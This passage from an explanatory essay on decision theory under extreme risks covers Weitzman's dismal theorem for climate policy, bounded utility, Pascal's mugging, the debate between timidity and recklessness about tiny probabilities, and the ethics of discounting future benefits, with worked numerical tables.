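In the first two rows, the thin-tailed distribution gives the stronger case for cutting emissions because it makes moderately high temperatures more likely, and the cap limits how much the most extreme ones matter. Pindyck concludes that knowing whether a tail is fat is not enough to decide how strict climate policy should be.

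The lower rows support Weitzman. Moving the cap from 1% of today's consumption to 0.1% makes almost no difference with a thin tail, but raises the value nearly fivefold with a fat one. Weitzman objects that all such caps replace infinity with a large number that depends on where the analyst puts the cap, and there is little evidence about where it should go.

A computer simulation can impose a cap without anyone choosing it. Climate economists often run a model thousands of times with random inputs and average the results. With the probabilities in the earlier table, 10,000 runs would usually include about ten of the mildest collapses and none of the one-in-a-million kind, even though the one-in-a-million row adds far more to expected marginal utility than the three rows above it combined. Weitzman therefore recommends oversampling the worst scenarios, including losses of 99% of consumption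 or more.

### Weitzman's bound and the value of a statistical life

Weitzman also needs a bound, and he bases it on the value of a statistical life. This is the amount of money people require to accept a small increase in their risk of dying, divided by that increase. If someone wants $1,000 to accept an extra risk of 1 in 10,000, the value is $10 million. Estimates for individuals are very roughly 100 times annual consumption per person.

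His version, which he calls λ, applies to the end of civilisation or of life on Earth. (In health economics, the same symbol stands for the price of a unit of health.) He treats consumption below a certain level as death, and chooses that level to match λ. If η is 2, the level is 1/(1 + λ) of today's consumption, so it is about 1% when λ is 100 and about 0.1% when λ is 1,000. For any fixed λ, the value of a guaranteed unit of future consumption is finite. The theorem says that this value grows without limit as λ does.

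With η at 2, the most that society should pay to remove a probability p of catastrophe is pλ/(1 + pλ) of its consumption.

| λ | To remove a 0.5% chance of catastrophe | To remove a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 1% |
| 1 million | 99.98% | 50% |

Weitzman himself gives the 83% figure. He hopes at best to know λ to within a factor of ten, but a tenfold difference in λ changes the payment from a third of all consumption to 83% of it.

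With the bound, probability affects the decision again. At a λ of 1,000, society would give up 83% of its consumption to remove the larger risk but only 0.1% to remove the smaller one. Millner cites a theorem by Graciela Chichilnisky that, with any bounded utility function, changes in sufficiently unlikely events cannot reverse a strict preference between two policies. He concludes that even an enormous bound removes the problem for policy choice. But how unlikely the events must be depends on the bound. At a λ of 1 million, a one-in-a-million risk still justifies giving up half of all consumption.

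### A smoother floor and its cost

Millner proposes a utility function that levels off gradually. It adds a constant, ν (nu), to a multiple of consumption, which keeps both utility and marginal utility finite at zero consumption. In his test, with a fat-tailed distribution and η set to 4, the value of a guaranteed unit of future consumption changes by a factor of about 100 million as ν goes from 0.001 to 1. That value changes little when ν is above 1, so he suggests setting ν in that range.

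That choice has a drawback he does not discuss. By his own formula, relative risk aversion at today's consumption is always below 1 when ν is above 1, while the usual estimates are 1.5 to 4. A function that is insensitive to the exact bound therefore implies that people are much less averse to ordinary risks than economists think.

Millner also shows that total utility for society may be unbounded even if each person's utility function is bounded. Suppose half the population has a caution level of 1, a quarter has a level of 2, an eighth has a level of 3, and so on. A person at level n gets utility −1/(0.1 + C)^n from consumption C, which cannot fall below −10^n. If consumption drops to 0.3, that person's utility is −2.5^n. Each level has half as many people as the one before, but 2.5 times the loss per person, so the total diverges. A real population is finite, so the total would be too,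 but a few very cautious people could account for most of it.

### Very large losses and infinite ones

Nordhaus suggests a practical way to tell a large expected loss from an infinite one. Suppose planners are deciding how far from a fault line to build. They first consider only earthquakes that happen at least once a century, and arrive at 100 metres. They then repeat the calculation, adding earthquakes that happen once in 1,000 years, then once in 10,000 years, and so on. If the distance settles at 150 metres, extreme events matter but there is still a best distance. If it rises to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, and never settles, no finite distance is best.

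The essay's climate example should pass this test, because the total loss to trillions of people is finite if each person's loss has a limit. Weitzman's infinity comes instead from utility that has no lower limit, and it can arise with only one person.

Strict climate policy can be justified without assuming an infinite loss. Pindyck argues that if there is a significant chance of warming above 10 °C, and people agree that this would be catastrophic, governments should act quickly whether or not the tail is fat.

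Money spent on climate change cannot be spent on other threats, such as pandemics and nuclear terrorism. Pindyck imagines twelve catastrophes, each of which would justify spending 10% of national income if it were the only one. Together they would require 120% of national income, so society has to spend less on each. Weitzman replies that few other threats are as likely to be catastrophic as climate change, and that their existence is no reason to ignore climate change. With finite losses, a government can compare how much each extra dollar would reduce each risk. If all twelve expected losses stay infinite whatever it spends, it cannot use them to decide how to divide the money.

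## Bounded utility: how a ceiling restores decisions, and its price

A ceiling and a floor on utility make every expected utility finite. If every outcome scores between −100 and 100, so does any average of them, whatever the probabilities and however many outcomes there are. The order of addition also stops mattering. The Pasadena game has no settled value because its gains and its losses each add up to infinity. With these bounds, the gains and the losses each contribute at most 100, so every order gives the same total.

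Limiting the St Petersburg gamble's prizes to 2^30 dollars brought its expected value down to $31. A ceiling on utility works similarly. If utility equals the prize up to 2^m and stays at 2^m for larger prizes, the gamble's expected utility is m + 1, so doubling the ceiling adds only 1. A ceiling of 2^50, about a quadrillion, gives an expected utility of 51, and a ceiling of 2^100 gives 101.

A ceiling also removes the ties. The Petrograd game, which pays 1 more each time, now has an expected utility almost 1 higher than the St Petersburg gamble, and a 50% chance of playing has half the expected utility of playing for certain. If heaven has a finite utility, someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to wager for God gets half as much expected utility from heaven as someone who wagers outright.

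### What the theorems of Fishburn and Arrow assume

In *Relative Net Utility and the Saint Petersburg Paradox*, Muller and Marwala (2019) describe a bound on utility or on the number of tosses as the most favoured explanation of the paradox. Menger's games are one reason to want a bound, and two later theorems give another by showing that some plausible rules for preferences require one.

Savage derived expected utility from seven postulates about preferences between acts, where an act assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. In 1970 Peter Fishburn published a proof that the seven postulates together imply bounded utility. They require a person to rank all acts, including those with infinitely many possible outcomes. Under the last postulate, one act is at least as good as another if it is at least as good as every outcome the other could produce.

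With unbounded utility, the St Petersburg gamble is better than any single payoff of the Petrograd gamble, and vice versa. The last postulate then implies that the two gambles are equally good. But Petrograd always pays more than St Petersburg, so the other postulates imply that it is better.

The economist Kenneth Arrow also assumed a complete ranking of acts and a continuity condition. If one act is better than another, changing its outcome in a sufficiently unlikely event should not reverse the preference. Petrograd is better than the St Petersburg gamble. But if the organiser cancels all of Petrograd's prizes after toss n, its expectation becomes finite, so it is worse than the St Petersburg gamble. This is true however large n is, and so however unlikely the cancelled prizes are. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) traces the conflict between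 unbounded utility and continuity back at least to Arrow's work in 1965.

Someone who wants to keep unbounded utility can refuse to rank gambles with infinitely many outcomes, since the usual axioms for gambles with finitely many outcomes allow utility to be unbounded. Kosonen notes in *Expected Value Fanaticism* that standard axiom systems typically do require a bound, but the theorems that establish this requirement don't determine how high the bound should be.

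### Where to put the ceiling

A flat ceiling makes people indifferent to any gain beyond it. A function that approaches its ceiling without reaching it avoids this. For x lives saved, one such function is

U(x) = 1 − e^(−x/K)

Every extra life saved adds some utility, but the total never reaches the maximum of 1. K sets how quickly utility levels off, with K lives giving 63% of the maximum. The first life is worth about 1/K, so the maximum is worth about K times as much.

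Suppose a donor can either save one life for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10^15 lives. The gamble saves 1,000 lives in expectation.

| K | Utility of the sure life | Expected utility of the gamble | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10^−6 | 10^−12 | Sure life, by a factor of a million |
| 10^12 | 10^−12 | 10^−12 | Almost exactly tied |
| 10^13 | 10^−13 | 10^−12 | Gamble, by a factor of 10 |
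| 10^15 | 10^−15 | 6.3 × 10^−13 | Gamble, by a factor of 632 |

A gamble that succeeds with probability p has an expected utility of at most p, so saving one life for certain is better whenever p is below about 1/K. Choosing K therefore means choosing the lowest probability of success at which one would ever give up saving that life.

A low K gives strange answers in large disasters. With K at a million, saving 10 million people for certain counts as better than a 99.99% chance of saving 8 billion. Raising K to 10^11 fixes this. A 50% chance of saving 8 billion people is then worth about as much as saving 3.9 billion for certain, close to the expected number of 4 billion. The donor still refuses the one-in-a-trillion gamble, but would now give up a life for a one-in-ten-billion chance of a large enough benefit. Kosonen points out that a very high ceiling can still lead to choices that seem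 fanatical.

The ceiling also matters in arguments about human extinction. Russell (2023), in *On two arguments for fanaticism*, cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that lowering existential risk (the risk of extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential) by one part in 10^24 does more good than saving 100,000 lives. If we measure utility from a baseline of zero, a ceiling K below about 10^29 blocks this conclusion, but a higher one may not.

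### Pascal's mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging in 2007. In Bostrom's 2009 version, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him generously the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger keeps raising the offer. Pascal hands over the wallet when the offer reaches 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life.

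If Pascal's utility is unbounded, the mugger can always find a large enough offer, unless Pascal's confidence in the promise falls at least as fast as the promised utility rises. His confidence may well fall that fast, since bigger promises are harder to believe. But then his defence depends on his probabilities being accurate even when they are too small for him to check against evidence.

With a ceiling, raising the offer eventually stops helping the mugger. Suppose Pascal values his wallet at one happy day and his ceiling, K, is a million happy days. If he thinks there is less than a one-in-a-million chance that the mugger will keep his promise, he should refuse, whatever the offer. If K is 10^15 days, he should hand over the wallet for a large enough offer, even at a chance of one in a trillion. In Yudkowsky's original version, the mugger threatens to kill an enormous number of people,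 so resisting him requires a floor on utility too.

### The devil's deals

Beckstead and Thomas show that the difficulty of placing the ceiling is part of a more general problem. Someone on their deathbed has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999. He then keeps offering new exchanges, each time multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each exchange looks good. After accepting 50,000 of them, the person has a ticket for 10^50,000 years that works with a probability below 10^−21, and dies that night.

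There are three ways to respond, each with a price:

- **Recklessness:** accept that the last ticket is better than the first. In general, for any sure gain and any positive probability, some larger finite gain with that probability is better.
- **Timidity:** refuse one of the exchanges, even though the loss of probability is tiny and the devil may increase the prize as much as he likes. This has to happen however strictly one defines "tiny".
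- **Non-transitivity:** accept that each ticket is better than the one before, but deny that the last is better than the first.

Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to give up transitivity, but they think someone could reasonably become more confident in giving it up because of the problems with the other two options.

A person with the utility function above, applied to years of life, would stop at a point that depends on K.

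| K, in years | Last exchange accepted | Prize | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4th | 10,000 years | 99.6% |
| 10^100 | 101st | 10^101 years | 90% |
| 10^5,000 | 5,001st | 10^5,001 years | 0.7% |

All three people are timid in Beckstead and Thomas's sense, but the third still ends up almost certain to die that night.

Under expected utility theory, any ceiling on utility leads to timidity. Suppose the ceiling is 1 and someone has a sure prize with a utility of 0.9995. If they exchange it for a 0.999 chance of something better and nothing otherwise, their expected utility will be at most 0.999, so no prize is large enough to justify the exchange. The same argument works for a smaller loss of probability if the sure prize is closer to the ceiling. Having no ceiling leads to recklessness, because for any probability p, however small, there is a prize with more than 1/p times the utility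 of the sure gain, and a chance p of that prize has the higher expected utility. Someone who accepts expected utility theory and transitivity therefore has to choose between timidity and recklessness.

### A limit on value or an attitude to risk

Two people could use the same bounded utility function for different reasons. One might believe that value itself has a limit, so that a world with 10^15 happy people is hardly better than one with 10^14. The other might believe that each additional happy life is as good as the last, but refuse to give up a sure gain for a remote chance of a much larger one. They would still make the same choices between gambles.

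The first belief conflicts with many moral theories. On the usual utilitarian view, for example, saving n lives is n times as good as saving one. Beckstead and Thomas allow that the value of extra years in one person's life might have a limit, though they are sceptical. They find a limit less plausible for other goods, such as the number of lives saved.

The second belief requires an extreme aversion to risk. A person with logarithmic utility is averse to risk, but their utility has no ceiling. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, a leading alternative, represents caution by adjusting the probabilities instead. A cautious person might square the probability of winning, so that a one-in-a-trillion chance gets a weight of 10^−24. A prize of 10^25 lives would still beat one life for certain. If utility is unbounded, any adjustment that gives every positive probability a positive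 weight lets a large enough prize outweigh a certain benefit, however small the chance of winning. To be timid, a follower of this theory would need a ceiling on utility, and since the theory handles risk separately, the ceiling would most naturally represent a limit on value.

### Losses that no gain can outweigh

Beckstead and Thomas list several drawbacks of timidity. The first is that a trivial loss in an unlikely case can outweigh an enormous gain in a much more likely one.

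In their example, a raffle ticket has a 10% chance of activating a machine that saves lives, and the machine fails 1% of the time. Suppose the machine saves 100 million people when it works and 995 when it fails. An upgrade would save a billion when it works and 994 when it fails. Someone with a K of a million should refuse the upgrade. At 100 million lives, utility is so close to its ceiling that another 900 million add less than 10^−43, while the one extra life lost when the machine fails subtracts about 10^−6. They should still refuse if the upgrade would save more than a billion people.

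Timidity can also lead to extreme caution at even odds. Suppose a coin toss gives 10^10 years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. A second gamble gives 10^80 years on heads, but adds one second of misery on tails. If 10^10 years is close enough to the ceiling, the extra second matters more than the extra years, so the first gamble is better. This conclusion is harder to dismiss than the devil's last deal because the odds of a fair coin are easy for everyone to understand.

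### Lives that nobody can affect

If utility depends on the total number of good lives, people in distant galaxies can affect what we should do here, even if we can't affect them.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a distant galaxy contains 30 million happy people, and otherwise it is empty. We can choose between two projects. The first would create 3 × 10^19 happy lives here, but only if the distant people exist. The second would create 30 million happy lives here with a probability of one in two trillion, and only if the distant galaxy is empty. The first project is a trillion times as likely to succeed and would create a trillion times as many lives. With a K of a million, however, the second has about ten times as much expected utility. When the first project succeeds, the distant lives have already brought utility so close to its ceiling that the new ones add almost nothing.

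Russell describes a way to keep distant events from changing how we rank projects here, which is to give each region its own bounded utility and add them up. But because each region's value then has a limit, no number of extra happy people in one galaxy can make up for a large enough loss in another. Moving people between galaxies could also make the universe better or worse, even if everyone's life stayed the same.

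Ignorance about the past can have a similar effect. In Beckstead and Thomas's "lingering doubt" case, people live in a utopia whose historians say that life has been good for a very long time. According to a few unlikely conspiracy theories, earlier generations faked the records to hide a much worse past. The utopians can give everyone alive a modest benefit if the historians are right, or a few people the same benefit if the conspiracy theories are right.

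Suppose K is 10^13, and the total good so far is 50K if the historians are right and K if they are wrong. The chance that they are wrong is one in a billion. Helping one person if they are wrong has about 190 times the expected utility of giving the same help to 10 billion people if they are right. A person with a ceiling on utility would therefore bet on a very unlikely story, which is the kind of choice the ceiling was supposed to prevent.

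### A floor under suffering

A floor on utility makes people seek risk when they face disasters. Suppose the loss of x lives has a utility of −(1 − e^(−x/K)), where K is one million. Losing 10 million people for certain has a utility of −0.99995. A 99.99% chance of losing 8 billion people has an expected utility of −0.9999, which is slightly better. Someone with this utility function would accept near-certain extinction for a one-in-10,000 chance of losing nobody.

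This risk-seeking is a serious problem for anyone who uses a floor to avoid Weitzman's infinite losses. Raising K moves the problem to larger disasters but does not remove it. Beckstead and Thomas find this kind of risk-seeking especially implausible, and doubt that extra years of suffering matter less and less as they accumulate.

The alternative is a ceiling without a floor. Russell gives the example U(n) = −2^(−n), where n is the number of happy lives, which never rises above zero. With this function, a known number of distant lives never affects a choice, because adding a fixed number to every outcome multiplies every expected utility by the same amount. But if negative values of n stand for unhappy lives, utility falls very quickly. Ten unhappy lives score −1,024, and 40 score about −1.1 trillion, so a one-in-a-billion risk of 40 unhappy lives is worse than 10 unhappy lives for certain.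 Because utility has no lower limit, a suitable gamble over ever worse but less likely disasters would have an expected utility of minus infinity.

### Small changes in middling probabilities

Ceilings and floors work best for a choice between a sure thing and a remote chance. Tarsney (2023) argues in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that real decisions are rarely like that. A candidate usually has some chance of winning without a particular person's vote, and that vote raises the chance slightly. Humanity likewise has some chance of surviving this century, and a donation might change that chance by a tiny amount.

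Bounded utility can give more weight to tiny shifts in probability than expected value does. Suppose humanity has a 50% chance of a future with 10^15 good lives and a 50% chance of one with 10^15 lives that are as bad as the others are good. Utility has both a ceiling and a floor, with K at 10^13. Adding a million good lives to whichever future occurs raises expected utility by about 4 × 10^−51, because both futures are very close to a limit. Moving a probability of 10^−50 from the bad future to the good one raises it by 2 × 10^−50, about five times as much.

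Here the ceiling and the floor make the decision-maker more fanatical than a person who maximises the expected number of good lives minus bad ones. That person would choose the million lives, because the change in probability is worth only 2 × 10^−35 lives.

Tarsney proves that no ranking can reject all bets of this kind if it has no cycles, respects a weak dominance principle, and allows any outcome to be made better or worse. Tarsney recommends leaving some of these options unranked, so that a person may take such a bet or decline it.

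### The costs of recklessness

Recklessness has problems even without expected utility theory. Beckstead and Thomas build a version of the St Petersburg gamble from recklessness alone. They start with any prize. By recklessness, there is a second prize so large that a one-in-two chance of it is better than the first prize for certain. There is then a third prize so large that a one-in-four chance of it is better than the second prize for certain, and so on.

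A single gamble can combine all these chances, with a one-in-two chance of the second prize, a one-in-four chance of the third, and so on. This gamble is at least as good as a one-in-four chance of the third prize and nothing otherwise, which is better than getting the second prize for certain. The same argument applies to every prize, so the gamble is better than any prize it offers.

A reckless person therefore has to reject one of two principles. The first is that an option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens. The second is that an option is better than another if it is better than every possible result of the other. The gamble is better than all its own results, but it cannot be better than itself. Lin's trouble with her two tickets has the same source, and it extends to people who do not maximise expected utility.

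Recklessness also leads to an obsession with infinity. If some finite prize makes a tiny chance worth taking, an infinite prize with the same probability must be at least as good. A reckless person would therefore prefer any chance of an infinite gain to any certain finite gain. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that our descendants are almost sure, and correct, that infinite value is impossible. If they are reckless, they are likely to spend nearly all their resources looking for it instead of building a finite utopia.

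In ordinary decisions, this obsession might change people's reasons more than their choices. A civilisation that survives and flourishes is probably also the one most likely to find infinite value, if there is any. But the main reason not to smoke would be to live long enough for someone to discover how to give you infinite value, and lung cancer itself would be a minor consideration.

### Wilkinson's defence

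*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) accepts recklessness, which it calls fanaticism. In its opening example, a donor has $2,000, which would certainly save one life if spent on bed nets. The donor could instead fund research on computers made from positronium, an exotic form of matter. That research has a minuscule chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. Most people would choose the nets, and Wilkinson admits to sharing that intuition.

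Wilkinson gives little weight to this intuition because people handle small probabilities badly. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in a million. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. These mistakes show that people often treat 1% as zero, but they are weaker evidence about someone who understands that a probability is one in 10^100 and still declines the bet.

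Wilkinson also argues that multiplying all the stakes by the same number should not change which option is better. Bounded utility violates this principle. With K at 100, a 90% chance of saving two lives is better than saving one for certain. When the stakes are 300 times larger, saving 300 people for certain is better than a 90% chance of saving 600. Wilkinson thinks this change in ranking would be reasonable for money or apples, which people may value less as they get more, but not for moral value itself, since each unit of value is by definition worth the same as any other.

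This is a good objection to someone who says that later lives are worth less while accepting that every life adds equally to the total. Someone who sees the ceiling as an attitude to risk can answer that they are more cautious when more is at stake. Wilkinson replies that a decision rule should depend only on how the outcomes compare in value.

Kosonen presents a simple version of a further argument, which appeals to distant lives. In an example with small numbers, a safe option creates one happy life here, while a risky one has a 40% chance of creating four. Neither option affects the people on a distant planet, whose future is also uncertain.

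| Happy lives | 40% chance | 20% chance | 20% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe option, here | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Risky option, here | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Distant planet | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Safe option plus planet | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Risky option plus planet | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

With the planet included, both options have a 20% chance of two lives and a 20% chance of three. The risky option also has a 40% chance of four lives and a 20% chance of one, while the safe option has a 20% chance of four and a 40% chance of one. The risky option is therefore better by stochastic dominance, the principle that shifting probability from worse outcomes to better ones improves a prospect. If the planet should make no difference to the choice, the risky option is better without it too.

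The same construction works for a one-in-a-million chance of 1,000,001 lives, with a distant population anywhere from zero to a million. It works for any smaller probability if the numbers are large enough, so anyone who accepts both principles has to accept recklessness.

Wilkinson's preferred argument uses uncertainty about something independent of the choice, such as what happened in the ancient Indus Valley. If the uncertainty is of the right kind, adding it can make a risky option stochastically dominate a safe one, even though the risky option is no better on its own. Someone who rejects recklessness must then prefer the risky option while the history is unknown. But if known facts about the past don't affect the ranking, this person can predict that they would no longer think the risky option better after learning what had happened, whatever it was. Wilkinson finds this more absurd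 than recklessness.

### Russell's assessment

Russell finds neither of the arguments from distant events persuasive, because the general principles behind them lead to contradictions.

The first principle is that distant events beyond our influence never affect which option is better. Suppose a St Petersburg gamble pays two happy lives, or four, or eight, and so on. A worse gamble has the same probabilities, but each prize is one life smaller. If distant events don't affect the ranking, having the better gamble both here and in a distant galaxy must be better than having the worse one in both places.

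Russell then links the games with one extra coin. If it lands heads, the worse gamble here pays one life, and the distant one pays one life less than twice the better gamble's prize. If it lands tails, the two payouts are swapped. Each still has a one-in-two chance of paying one life, a one-in-four chance of three and a one-in-eight chance of seven. But together they always pay exactly twice the better gamble's prize, as would two copies of the better gamble decided by the same tosses, so the pair that was supposed to be worse is equally good.

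A defender of the argument can restrict the principle to prospects with finitely many outcomes. This removes the contradiction, and the argument still leads to recklessness. Russell asks why distant events should be irrelevant only in those cases, since the reasons for ignoring them seem to apply to all prospects. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that modest exceptions may be tolerable but the dramatic ones required by timidity are not. Russell is unsure what distinguishes the two kinds.

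A worse problem for the Indus Valley argument is that two of its premises are inconsistent with its conclusion, recklessness. One premise is stochastic dominance. The other says that if one option would be no better than another whatever we learned, it is no better now. By stochastic dominance, Petrograd is better than an independent St Petersburg gamble. But whatever Petrograd pays will be finite, and a reckless person prefers the St Petersburg gamble to any finite payoff. The second premise then implies that Petrograd is no better now, which contradicts stochastic dominance. Maximising a bounded expected utility satisfies both premises.

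Here, too, a weaker principle reverses the result. Russell replaces the assumption about learning with Savage's sure-thing principle, which covers only finite lists of cases. Combined with the irrelevance of known distant events and a few other conditions, this principle implies recklessness about gains, losses or both. For example, the function −2^(−n) leads to recklessness about losses but not gains, because it has a ceiling but no floor.

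Russell concludes that every consistent view is strange and doesn't claim to know whether recklessness is true. Beckstead and Thomas argue that this kind of uncertainty can make a person reckless. Suppose someone applies expected utility theory to moral uncertainty and gives some weight to every theory they consider possible. One theory puts a ceiling of 1 on the utility of saving lives and gets 99% of the weight. The other adds a millionth for each life saved, without limit, and gets 1%. When x lives are saved and x is large, the combined utility is about 0.99 + x/100,000,000, which has no ceiling.

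The person could avoid this by following only the theory they think most likely. But they would then have to ignore the other theory even when two options are equally good under the first and one is much better under the second.

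## Discounting future benefits and losses

A ceiling on utility limits how much any outcome can count, while discounting gives outcomes less weight the later they occur. *Keeping it Real* recommends discounting for both artificial intelligence and climate change. Discounting at a rate r per year means multiplying a benefit that arrives in t years by 1/(1 + r)^t before adding it to the total.

### The value of an endless benefit

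Suppose a project yields one unit of benefit every year for ever, starting now. The undiscounted total is infinite. With a positive discount rate, the total is

S = 1 + 1/(1 + r) + 1/(1 + r)² + …

The terms after the first are the same series delayed by a year, so they add up to S/(1 + r). Solving S = 1 + S/(1 + r) gives

S = 1 + 1/r

The project is therefore worth 51 units at 2% and 1,001 units at 0.1%.

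| Discount rate | Value of one unit a year for ever | Units in 100 years worth one unit now | Units in 500 years worth one unit now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,001 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| 0.5% | 201 | 1.6 | 12 |
| 1.1% | 92 | 3.0 | 240 |
| 2% | 51 | 7.2 | 20,000 |
| 3% | 34 | 19 | 2.6 million |

Discounting lives at 2% a year makes saving one person now count as much as saving about 7 people a century from now or 20,000 people five centuries from now.

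A low discount rate makes the total finite, but the far future can still dominate it. Benefits more than a century away make up about 90% of the project's value at a rate of 0.1% a year, and 14% at 2%. A funder who wants the decision to depend mainly on the next few decades therefore needs a much higher rate than one who only wants a finite total.

### Benefits that grow

If the benefit grows by a proportion g each year, each term in the sum is (1 + g)/(1 + r) times the one before. The terms shrink only if r is greater than g, and in that case the total is (1 + r)/(r − g) times the first year's benefit. If r is less than or equal to g, the total is infinite.

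Suppose benefits grow at 3% a year and the discount rate is 2% a year. The discounted benefit is 1 now, 2.7 in a century and 131 in five centuries, so the total over all years grows without limit.

Even when the total discounted benefit is finite, it can be very sensitive to the forecast growth rate. At a discount rate of 2%, a benefit that grows at 1.9% a year forever is worth 1,020 times its first-year value, and one that grows at 1.99% is worth 10,200 times as much. The calculation divides by the discount rate minus the growth rate, which is close to zero here, so an error of 0.09 percentage points in the growth forecast changes the total tenfold. A tiny error in a near-zero cost can have the same effect.

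This makes the essay's example of artificial intelligence a hard case. If machines kept designing better machines and the benefits grew ever faster, their growth would eventually overtake any constant discount rate, but any positive rate would give a finite total if the benefits eventually levelled off.

### Gambles that discounting leaves alone

Discounting only affects benefits that arrive later. If someone plays the St Petersburg gamble and collects the prize today, every prize keeps its full weight and the expected value is still infinite. Delaying payment by a century doesn't help either. At a discount rate of 2% a year, the delay divides every prize by about 7.2, so the expected value remains infinite.

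Discounting does help when a prize is large because it lasts a long time. Suppose the gamble pays 2^n years of happy life, starting now. At a discount rate of 2% a year, no prize can be worth more than 51 undiscounted years, and the whole gamble is worth about 5.8 such years.

Discounting then works like a ceiling on utility and leads to the same timidity. Someone who discounts at 2% would accept three of the devil's exchanges, for a 99.7% chance of living 1,000 years. They would refuse the fourth, because the next 9,000 years are worth too little to them to justify an extra 0.1% chance of dying that night.

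### The Ramsey rule

Economists usually explain the discount rate with a formula named after the mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg

Here g is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and η is the parameter from CRRA utility that sets how fast extra consumption loses value. The other term, δ (delta), is the rate of pure time preference. Many governments and economists add an allowance for a third reason to discount, the chance that a catastrophe prevents the benefit from arriving.

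One reason to discount future benefits is that later generations will probably be richer. If consumption grows by 1.5% a year, people in a century will consume 4.4 times as much as we do. With η at 1.25, an extra pound will be worth about a sixth as much to them as it is to us. If people became poorer instead, ηg would be negative and an extra pound would be worth more to them than to us.

The risk of extinction is another reason to discount future benefits. If there is a 10% chance that nobody will be alive in a century, a benefit planned for that date has a 90% chance of reaching anyone. This discount is the ordinary weighting of outcomes by their probabilities.

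Pure time preference is the discounting that remains after accounting for wealth and risk. If two people are equally well off and equally certain to exist, but one lives a century later, only pure time preference gives the later person's welfare less weight.

The wealth term applies to money and gives no reason to count a rich person's life for less than a poor person's. British guidance has therefore discounted health at 1.5% instead of the standard 3.5%, as Freeman and Groom (2026) explain in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*. They recommend converting health into money and discounting it at the standard rate, but the result is almost the same if the money value of health rises by 2% a year.

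Discounting for growing wealth can make an endless total finite even without pure time preference. Suppose a climate policy saves 1% of consumption every year. The saving grows at the same rate as consumption, so the discounted sum converges only if δ + ηg is greater than g. With η at 1, this requires a positive δ. With η at 1.25, growth of 1.5% and no pure time preference, the discount rate is 1.875%, and the policy is worth about 270 times its first-year saving. But this discounting works only for benefits measured in consumption. If the policy saves a constant number of lives each year, discounting for wealth does not limit the total.

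### The case against pure time preference

Ramsey himself thought δ should be zero. In 1928 he called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to a weak imagination. Freeman and Groom's *Technical Annexes Green Book Discount Rate Review* notes that he added up utility over an infinite future without discounting. He avoided an infinite total by assuming a highest possible level of enjoyment, which he called Bliss, and minimising the total shortfall from it.

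The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that the date of a harm has no moral importance in itself. In one of his examples, someone leaves broken glass in a wood and a child steps on it a hundred years later. The injury is as bad as it would have been the next day, and burying the glass would have prevented it.

Parfit thought that people who defend discounting often have some other belief in mind, which they should state directly. For example, they may believe that no generation has to make extreme sacrifices for later ones. Without discounting, a permanent gain of 0.001 units a year is worth more than any finite loss today, so the present generation might have to give up almost everything for tiny improvements that last for ever. Parfit replied that if we believe no generation has to make such sacrifices, we should adopt that as a limit, since it doesn't imply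 that a death in 2400 matters less than a death now.

Another defence of discounting is that we may favour people close to us, such as our children, over distant descendants. Parfit accepted some such partiality but thought that the weight we give to later people should level off above zero, because strangers still count for something and partiality doesn't excuse seriously harming them. Discounting of this kind can't make an endless total finite. If a year of benefits always counts for at least 1% of its full value, infinitely many years still add up to infinity.

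In 1992 Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen made the point by asking readers to imagine dying young of cancer because Cleopatra had once wanted an extra helping of dessert. At a discount rate of only 1%, a benefit in her lifetime outweighs a loss today more than 700 million times as large.

### What Koopmans and Diamond proved

A different defence of pure time preference is that a consistent ranking of endless futures may require it. In 1960 the economist Tjalling Koopmans set out several conditions for such a ranking:

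- Small enough changes to a future never reverse a clear preference.
- What happens in at least one year makes a difference.
- If two futures have the same first year, removing that year and moving everything else forward does not change which is better.
- Trade-offs between some years do not depend on what happens in the others.

He proved that a complete ranking with these properties has to be a discounted sum with a constant, positive rate. Removing a year doesn't change the ranking, so the weight on each year has to be the same fraction of the weight on the year before. If that fraction were 1, a future with one unit a year and a future with two would both have an infinite total, and the sum couldn't rank them.

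In 1965 Peter Diamond showed that the conflict arises even if we don't rank futures by adding up their benefits. We may want to treat years equally, so that swapping the benefits of two years never matters, and to rank one future above another if it is better in some year and worse in none. Diamond proved that no complete ranking can do both and also satisfy a continuity condition like Koopmans's first one.

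A simple version of the argument treats two futures as close if they are identical for long enough. Suppose a future has one unit of benefit this year and nothing afterwards. Equal treatment implies that it would be just as good if the unit arrived in year 1,000 or year 1,000,000. But the later the unit arrives, the closer the future is to one with no benefit. Continuity then implies that the unit is worth nothing, although a future that contains it should be better than one without it.

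These proofs show that anyone who rejects pure time preference must give up something else, such as continuity or a complete ranking of futures, but they don't show that later people matter less. Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, cites later proofs that a ranking that treats people equally whenever they live and counts every improvement is either incomplete or depends on the axiom of choice, so nobody can write it out explicitly. There are still ways to compare undiscounted futures within those limits.

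Ord also objects that discounting changes decisions in which nothing is infinite. Suppose someone adopts a discount rate of 2% a year only to make endless sums converge, then learns that humanity will certainly end in 200 years. Every total is now finite, so their reason for discounting is gone. But if they keep the rate, they will still choose to save one person today over seven people in a century.

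### Discounting for extinction

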